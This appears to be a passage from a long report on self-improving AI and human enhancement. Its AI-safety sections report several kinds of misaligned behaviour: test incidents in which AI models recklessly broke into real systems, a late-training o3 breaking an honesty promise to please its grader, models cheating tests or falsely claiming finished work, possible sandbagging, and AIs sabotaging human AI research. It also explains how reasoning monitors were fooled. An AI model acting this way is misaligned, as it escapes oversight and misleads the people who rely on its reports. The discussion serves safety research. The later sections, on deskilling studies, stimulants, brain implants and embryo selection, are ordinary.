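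Better computer security is a sensible condition for the first level but would do little at the third. Human feedback could still guide an AI that runs factories, but not one whose options people cannot understand. The same difficulty would affect enhancement. If a third-level AI offered to redesign human minds, people could refuse, but they might not be able to tell which designs they would have wanted.

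Conitzer infers from Favaro and Clark's essay for Anthropic that they do not expect a third-level outcome, and perhaps not even a second-level one, since they think elections, drug studies and friendships will still take their usual time. He does not know how anyone would argue that self-improvement will stop at the second level, and suspects few people have thought about it much. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine within a few years probably has at least the second level in mind, and should not rely on precautions that suit only the first.

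### What tests and incidents showed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, mainly because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything was simulated. After a fuller study, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

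Researchers replayed parts of the worst case, a test involving Claude Mythos 5, and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents are therefore evidence of misalignment, but not of models resisting correction.

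The four incidents also show how hard it already is to check what models do. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, so it relied partly on Claude to find out what Claude had done. One type of new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the worst incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning, though other safeguards would have caught it. In a fully automated process, monitors like these would replace human reviewers, and if they could be misled in the same way, adding more of them would help less than it seems.

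The evidence on inherited flaws is more encouraging. In a simulated copy of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Biased reasoning has generally declined across Anthropic's released models, and more alignment training reduced it further. Flaws therefore seem to be getting repaired from one model to the next instead of compounding, but people directed the repairs and never found a single root cause. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

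In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and an automated *grader* scores them. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what the model believed. They made two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the work and keeping an explicit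 promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when that was to deceive a supervisor. On several other coding tasks, the tendency also rose over the training run, by varying amounts. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would reliably remove the tendency, because a reward-seeking model could learn what earns a high score from the safety graders. Their experiment doesn't settle this or show what such a model would do if it were designing its successor. If it behaves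 well only where it expects someone to grade it, the risk is greatest in the parts of the research that people have stopped checking.

The third piece of evidence concerns overall risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a review for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report made them think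 its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If present models are safe mainly because they are limited, the reviewers' reassurance weakens with each gain in capability, and self-improvement is meant to produce large gains. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

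Better tests would help, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model could also underperform on purpose so that people underestimate its abilities and monitor it less.

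### Would an AI avoid building its successor?

Salib thinks the usual argument that self-improving AI is dangerous also gives an AI reason not to improve itself. If a more capable system with different aims is a threat to people, it is also a threat to a less capable AI. For example, an AI that makes paper clips might build a more powerful AI that collects steel, and the new system could take apart the first one's hardware for the steel. Copying its own scoring rule into the new system would not protect the first AI, because a system trained on that rule can still learn different aims, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. The first AI would have to identify its real aims, which are spread across billions of numbers in its network, and put them into the successor. Human alignment researchers face roughly the same problem. Salib writes that an AI would "fear" a successor, but notes that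 the word can be read as a metaphor for how such a system would act.

The outcome then depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning its successors. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks by far the most likely is that AI first recognises the danger, then becomes able to improve itself, and finally learns to align its successors. Ordinary filmgoers can recognise the danger, but far fewer people can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that acquired the abilities in this order would reach roughly human level, see the danger and stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. Its human developers would then have a chance to solve alignment first.

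In some of the other orders, an AI learns to align its successors before it can improve itself, and then improves itself without pausing. This looks very dangerous, but Salib argues that it is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. In that case, people should be able to solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI.

This argument offers limited comfort, because an AI that solved alignment would align its successor with itself. If its own aims were already wrong, it would have no further reason to hold back, and its successors would pursue those aims more effectively. Salib concedes in a footnote that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a more powerful system that perfectly shared its highest priorities. An AI that put no value on its own survival would accept replacement even more readily. But if it cared about some result in the world, it would still have reason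 to avoid a successor that might undo that result.

Evidence from 2026 suggests another gap in Salib's argument, which assumes an AI with lasting goals that a successor could frustrate. The models in Anthropic's incidents pursued their immediate tasks and showed no sign of wider goals, and the late version of o3 followed what it thought the grader rewarded. If a system like that were told to build a better model, its successor's aims might not matter to it at all. Claude already does much of the work on its own successors because people tell it to. Salib did not intend his argument to cover AI that people use as a tool to improve AI, and he warns that people might push past human level themselves.

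Salib also suggests that AI systems might cooperate to stop people from building more capable AI, by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results. He presents this as a way AI might save people from themselves, but it would also be a loss of control, because the AI would have prevented something people had decided to do. And if AI did hold its own progress at roughly human level, openly or secretly, the rapid advances in medicine and enhancement would not arrive on schedule.

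### Using AI to make AI safe

Another reply is that self-improvement can help with safety. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune defends his decision to co-found Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on this technology. He takes the dangers seriously but thinks someone will build it anyway. He and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search for a model's weaknesses, for example by generating a wide variety of prompts designed to make it misbehave. The search should get better as AI improves, and developers can use the results to correct the model automatically.

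Such methods help with failures that show up in a test. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but an automatic search might well have found that combination. The methods are less useful against a reward-seeking model, which may pass the tests because it recognises what the grader rewards. Each correction may then teach it more about the grader than about what people want.

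A more ambitious plan is to hand alignment research over to AI in stages. In the version Bowkis and colleagues examine, developers first build AI agents that can run experiments, and confirm that the agents are not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help people align the next generation and assess whether it is safe. If that generation passes, it helps assess the one after it, with people doing less each time. Proponents hope that each step is small enough for the current agents to manage. Anthropic's experiment with a group of Claude agents was an early example of the first stage.

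Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever schemes. The agents might produce convincing research that contains an error nobody notices, and people would then release a misaligned system in the belief that it was safe. Human research contains errors too, but they give several reasons to expect an AI's errors to be harder to spot:

- Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss.
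- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might give a test for scheming a file name that tells the model under test what it is for.
- Agents produce far more research, and reviewers under pressure read it less carefully.
- The arguments may eventually depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

Some of these errors are already common. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases. People can still catch most of this behavior because the tasks are easy to check and current models often write down what they plan to do.

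Combining correct results is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have an even chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. But if copies of one AI run the studies, they share their training and many of their assumptions. If all ten studies rely on an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and would miss the model if it is false, they will all miss it about one time in ten. Treating the studies as independent in a safety report would then understate the danger about a hundredfold.

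Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for work that people are bad at judging. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over, but they would have no direct way to confirm that it had. Or they could split a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim while a person judges the crucial point. Some of the smaller questions would still need judgement, and existing methods do not deal well with pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Researchers could test both approaches on finished research projects that the AI has never seen and where the right answer is known.

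This conclusion still leaves room for AI to help with alignment research. If AI speeds up capability research while people do all the safety work by hand, the safety work will fall behind even faster. Conitzer also favours some help from AI, but he calls *fully* automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. Once people start the process and step back, the AI they built to do the research is the last alignment work they will ever do, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of which of his three levels to prepare for. If developers are going to start full self-improvement regardless, he thinks an automated safety process is better than none, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". His impression is that the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.

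## What AI tools do to the abilities of the people who use them

The third premise is that self-improving AI would greatly speed up human enhancement. Most people who use AI to think better today use it as a cognitive aid, without surgery, drugs or changes to their genes. If such aids count as enhancement, AI already provides some of the promised enhancement. But an aid can improve a person's work while leaving their abilities unchanged or weaker.

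### Better work and better workers

Erler and Müller hold that a tool that augments someone's work enhances the person only if it also changes how their own body or mind functions. Suppose a woman writes reports that her editor would mark at 60 out of 100. With a chatbot she gets 80. A year later her employer cancels the subscription, and on her own she now gets 50. The chatbot augmented her work by 20 points while she had it, but it did not enhance her, since her own ability fell by 10. A colleague who wrote unaided all year might have improved from 60 to 65 through practice, and by that comparison she would have lost about 15 points. To detect these effects, researchers have to test people with and without the tool, and compare them with people who never had it.

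Two other studies are less discouraging than this example, because people lost the gains from AI when they worked without it but did not end up worse than they started. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better Facebook posts and performance reviews with AI, then did no better on later tasks by themselves. It also describes a trial by Wiles and colleagues, who called AI an "exoskeleton" because consultants could do data science with it but not after they lost access. According to *Brainrot* (2026), that trial had almost 1,000 participants.

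Erler and Müller don't think that every loss of this kind matters. Their example is Theodore, who wants his retirement savings invested well but doesn't want to learn how to invest. He can reasonably leave it to an adviser, human or artificial, and spend his time on something else. They are more troubled by a person who follows an AI on serious moral choices and can only repeat its reasons. Likewise, the writer loses little if she writes reports only because her job requires them, as long as the chatbot keeps working, but she loses much more if writing is how she finds out what she thinks.

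### Whether a tool can be part of the mind

Clark and Chalmers would question whether the score of 50 measures her ability. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagined two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga, and that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. In their view, a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it. On this view, taking away the writer's chatbot for the test impairs her thinking, as a head injury would.

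Erler and Müller list three conditions that Clark later gave for a tool to qualify: the person can rely on having it and normally uses it, accepts what it provides more or less automatically, and can easily get the information when needed.

The main objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argue that a thing can affect a process without being part of it. A pencil helps a mathematician calculate, but it doesn't do any of the mathematics. Defenders reply that neurons also only affect one another, so critics need to explain why some causes belong to the mind and others don't. Adams and Aizawa answer that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook mean something only because people interpret them. Philosophers still disagree about whether that difference is real.

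A chatbot fits the thesis less well than Otto's notebook does. Otto wrote the entries himself, whereas a chatbot produces new text by a process its user can't inspect. People who carefully check a chatbot's answers also don't meet Clark's second condition, because they don't accept the answers automatically. The more carefully they check, the weaker the case for counting the chatbot as part of their minds. The thesis also doesn't make dependence harmless, because if the chatbot is part of the writer's mind, her employer removed part of her mind when it cancelled the subscription.

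### Trials that take the tool away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared practising mathematics with and without AI at a high school in Turkey. The randomised trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later test. It also reports that a third group, whose chatbot gave hints and held back the answers, solved 127 percent more practice problems than students without AI and did about as well as them on the test.

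The hints removed the harm, but the students' extra success in practice led to no measurable gain in learning. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they may not notice the problem themselves. The trial's main weakness is that it covered only one school, one subject and six hours of practice, with a 2023 model.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults, in three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. One group worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it could give them the answers, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems. In the table, *d* is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how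 widely scores vary.

| Task | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved by those who never had it | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants could pass that filter if the AI gave them answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI, which left stronger participants in the group that worked alone. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before anyone used the AI, and the effect shrank by more than half.

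The people with AI had missed some practice, and they also seem to have become less willing to try. They would not have forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour, but in the first experiment they skipped 20 percent of the final problems, against 11 percent in the other group. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by giving up. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

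The study that attracted the most publicity, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), used scalp electrodes to measure brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays. Each person used a chatbot, a search engine or no tools for three sessions. The chatbot users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain areas is linked, and struggled to quote their own essays. In a fourth session, former chatbot users wrote without tools and still showed reduced connectivity.

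Only 18 people took part in that last session, including those who switched the other way. In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They also point out that the study's paper reports the same quoting result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places. Search-engine users quoted their essays about as well as people without tools, which is hard to reconcile with a mental "debt" that grows with any outside help. Weaker connectivity may reflect lower motivation or a different way of working, and people have little reason to memorise sentences a chatbot wrote.

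Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could answer, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Much else changed in schools over those ten years, so ChatGPT may not be the whole explanation. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped at the time, but the researchers detected no gain or loss afterwards.

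### Experienced doctors

Students who rely on AI may never acquire a skill, and people who already have one could lose it. Most of the direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began to use AI on some days and not on others. In the three months before this change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after it, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence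 interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, they found one in 25.3 percent of patients.

The fall in adenoma detection may mean that the doctors got worse, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors might have hurried. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

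Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, since the doctors did almost as many unassisted procedures as before. If AI was the cause, it probably affected their attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less focused and feel less responsible when it is switched off. Attention might recover faster than a forgotten skill.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to that idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The rate for the six experienced doctors did not change significantly; it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent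 afterward. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. Their apparent lasting gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may occur only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI. Their own trial can't settle this, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order and there was no comparison group. Nor does it rule out a real loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not fall, though the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

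### Uses that build skill and uses that replace it

The trials differ most in whether users still did the part of the work that the later test required. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then gave everyone a quiz without AI. The programmers who used the assistant scored 17 percent lower on the quiz (d = 0.74) and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

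| How people used the assistant | Time on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

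The people in the last row let the AI write the code and still learned. Full delegation saved less than five minutes. But the 26 people were spread over six patterns, an average of about four in each. They also chose how to work, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

Liu and colleagues partly answer that doubt. In their second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers had scored about the same on the test beforehand as people who mainly asked for hints. Afterwards, the answer-seekers solved 65 percent of the problems, while the hint-users solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which students got hints. Making help less convenient may also matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI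 help more often when it was more convenient, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

AI can sometimes teach people something new, which is harder than avoiding harm. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a mathematics trial with 274 participants in which those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, against 1.85 percent for those who received no help, though no help is a low standard for a tutor to beat. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than conventionally trained doctors, but the comparison involved only six doctors. Trainees whose AI marks polyps still have to steer the camera and look, and they learn at once what they missed, which is practice that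 a student who copies an answer doesn't get.

### Dependence, and the ability to check AI

For the proposal, cognitive aids have an advantage over implants and genetic changes because people can try them cheaply and stop. Many of the gains also don't require more advanced AI. Bastani and colleagues removed the harm by changing how a chatbot responded, without changing the underlying model.

Relying on an AI tool also means depending on whoever supplies it. A company can suddenly raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how the model behaves. Erler and Müller warn that a company could also program an AI adviser to steer people towards the company's own interests. People who no longer practise making such judgements themselves would find this hard to notice.

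A person can manage without investment skills, but a society that builds self-improving AI needs people who can check it. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging and code reading in their quiz because engineers need those skills to supervise AI. Engineers already approve some work that they cannot properly check. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who discussed news items with an AI judged them more accurately at the time but became worse at spotting fake items on their own.

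Short trials could miss this kind of decline because it may be slow. Suppose an engineer's skill fades by 2 percent a month and regular practice exactly replaces the loss. If AI takes over half the practice, skill falls gradually towards half its old level. It is about 3 percent lower after three months and 26 percent lower after three years. The 2 percent is invented, and real skills fade at very different rates. More reliable AI could make the problem worse, because people who rarely see an error get little practice at catching one.

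Companies could measure how fast checking skills fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving teams an AI checking tool in random order, so that some have used it for longer than others, and then testing everyone without it. If the long-term users do worse, a second randomised trial could test whether extra training restores what they lost. Aviation is a warning because the regulator encouraged pilots to keep practising but did not measure whether this worked.

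## How AI could speed up drugs, implants and genetic methods that raise intelligence

People who hope that AI will make humans more intelligent usually have in mind drugs, implants or genetic changes that act on the brain itself. Whether the third premise holds depends on how far these methods can raise a healthy person's ability, and on how much of their development AI can shorten.

### Stimulants and electrical stimulation

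Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the reabsorption of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals nerve cells use to signal to each other. Doctors prescribe it for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, keeps people awake. Some healthy students take one of these drugs hoping to learn faster.

The measured benefits are small. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports that an early meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues found that methylphenidate had some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or executive functions. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an effect of 1.4 standard deviations from Repantis's work, which would be enormous. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled more trials in 2020 and found much smaller effects, with methylphenidate at 0.21 standard deviations overall and 0.43 for recall, and modafinil at 0.12. On an IQ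 scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, 0.21 would be about 3 points. That comparison is loose, because the trials tested memory and attention rather than general intelligence, and the effect wears off within hours.

Some of the drugs' reputation may come from how they make people feel. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports that the drug had no effect on thinking across a range of doses but improved volunteers' sense of wellbeing. Many volunteers had near-perfect scores on the attention tests, so those tests could hardly have detected a gain. According to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, modafinil helps tired people more than rested ones, though repeated doses did not stop performance from falling during long sleep deprivation. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that stimulants work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training. The main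 harm of stimulants is dependence, and *The impact of neuroscience on society* says the law restricts methylphenidate and amphetamine because of this potential for abuse.

AI could find new compounds faster, but there may be an evolutionary reason why existing ones do so little. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg have asked why, if a small chemical change would make people smarter without any drawback, evolution has not already produced it. One possible answer is that the change once had a drawback that no longer matters. A brain that used more energy would have endangered people who often went hungry, but it would not be a problem for most people today. Drug designers, whether human or AI, would do well to look for changes of this kind.

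Electrical stimulation has a similar record. In the most common form, a weak current passes between electrodes on the scalp and makes the neurons beneath slightly more or less likely to fire. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Shrey Grover and colleagues got a more promising result in 2022, when they gave people aged 65 to 88 a rhythmic current for 20 minutes on four consecutive days. The participants' memory for word lists was still better a month later, though they may have been regaining something they had lost, which would be closer to treatment than enhancement. Stimulation can also improve one ability at the expense of another. In 2013, Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh found that stimulating one area helped people learn an invented number system but made them worse at using it automatically.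 AI could help find where to apply the current and at what rhythm for each brain, which people do badly by hand because there are so many combinations.

### Implants that restore and implants that enhance

Surgeons have given brain–computer interfaces to about a hundred people worldwide in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The best-known device comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the person tries to move a hand, software decodes the brain signals and moves a cursor.

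Brain implants can greatly benefit paralysed people. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient of Neuralink's implant, had spent eight years tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth, according to Vance's *The Merge*. After his surgery in January 2024, he could move a cursor by thought. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that several participants reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people average with a mouse, and that one exceeded this range in his first week. (Picking one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second would be 10 bits per second.) Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In a separate study, described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, a paralysed person typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of the words wrong.

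These results bring patients up to roughly what a healthy person can do. An able-bodied person who got the same implant would undergo brain surgery for about the same control that a computer mouse already provides. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or vision loss, and none tests whether an implant improves memory or reasoning.

A faster device might not help much either. Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, cites an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second in total. If people decide what to say or do at that rate, most of a faster device's capacity would go unused. A device that supported thinking itself would not face this limit. The nearest evidence is a 2018 experiment in which Robert Hampson and colleagues used electrodes in epilepsy patients'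 brains to record the activity that accompanied successful memorising, then played it back through the same electrodes. Memory improved by about 35 percent. But epilepsy often damages memory, and the patients already had the electrodes for medical reasons, so nobody knows how much a healthy person would gain.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, the company's first pivotal trial, meaning one large and strict enough to support an application to sell the device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains experimental. More than 30 people have received it so far. LINK is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦*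 (2026), each person's participation is expected to last about 24 months, and the FDA's review may then take another 12 to 18. Even if Neuralink recruited everyone immediately, it probably could not sell the device to ALS patients before late 2029. That makes the company's plan to put implants in healthy people by 2030, reported in UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, look optimistic.

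Surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and electrodes can fail. Several of Arbaugh's threads pulled back within weeks, though Neuralink recovered much of his performance by changing the software. The company reported in January 2026 that its first 21 participants had suffered no serious harm from the device. When none of *n* people is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, which is one in seven for 21 people. A paralysed person might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy student who wants to think faster probably should not.

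Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, wants to avoid surgery. It plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, without implants in brain tissue, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The company has raised $252 million but, according to Infobae, has not said publicly what its product will be for. UNIAN reports that a commercial product may take years or decades. An established method of reading the brain with ultrasound tracks blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, so this method would be slow for typing.

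OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes using AI to speed up the bioengineering and to interpret noisy brain signals in the finished device. Brain-controlled cursors already use AI to interpret such signals. If the device mainly gave its user a quicker connection to a chatbot, though, it would work much like a cognitive aid.

### How much parents can gain by choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. A doctor then implants the embryo with the highest score. Nobody alters any DNA, and the same parents could have had this child by chance.

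The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

**gain = E(n) × s**

E(n) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The term *s* is the spread of predicted scores among siblings, in IQ points.

That spread depends on the quality of the predictor. About half of the genetic variation in a population is between siblings, so a predictor that correlates with intelligence at *r* has a spread of about 15*r*/√2, or 10.6*r*. The correlation has to hold within families. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early predictors partly picked up genes that were merely common in well-off groups. Such genes can help distinguish rich families from poor ones, but they don't help parents choose between two of their own embryos.

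The next table applies the formula to three predictors.

| Embryos | Best predictor of 2016 (s = 1.95) | Herasight's claim (s = 4.55) | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (s = 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 24.3 |

The third column of gains comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. This assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos, which requires a predictor that explains half of all variation in intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous researcher Gwern, estimates that the common variants read by standard genetic tests could explain about 33 percent, which would limit the gain from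 ten embryos to about 9 points. The best predictor in 2016 explained 3 or 4 percent and would have added about 3 points.

Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, now claims a much larger gain. Its online calculator gives about 7 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos, assuming that the embryo implants, according to a reply to a reader in the magazine Aporia. To produce that gain, a predictor would have to explain about 18 percent of the variation in IQ, roughly five times as much as the 2016 predictor. The gain has only a little more than doubled because it grows with the square root of the variation explained.

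Part of the improvement may come from a correction for noisy tests. Suppose a predictor correlates at 0.35 with scores on a short quiz, and only 60 percent of the variation in those scores reflects lasting differences between people. Dividing 0.35 by the square root of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.45 with the underlying ability. The correction is standard, and parents care more about the ability than the quiz score. But if lasting differences actually explain more than 60 percent of the variation, the correction overstates the gain parents can expect.

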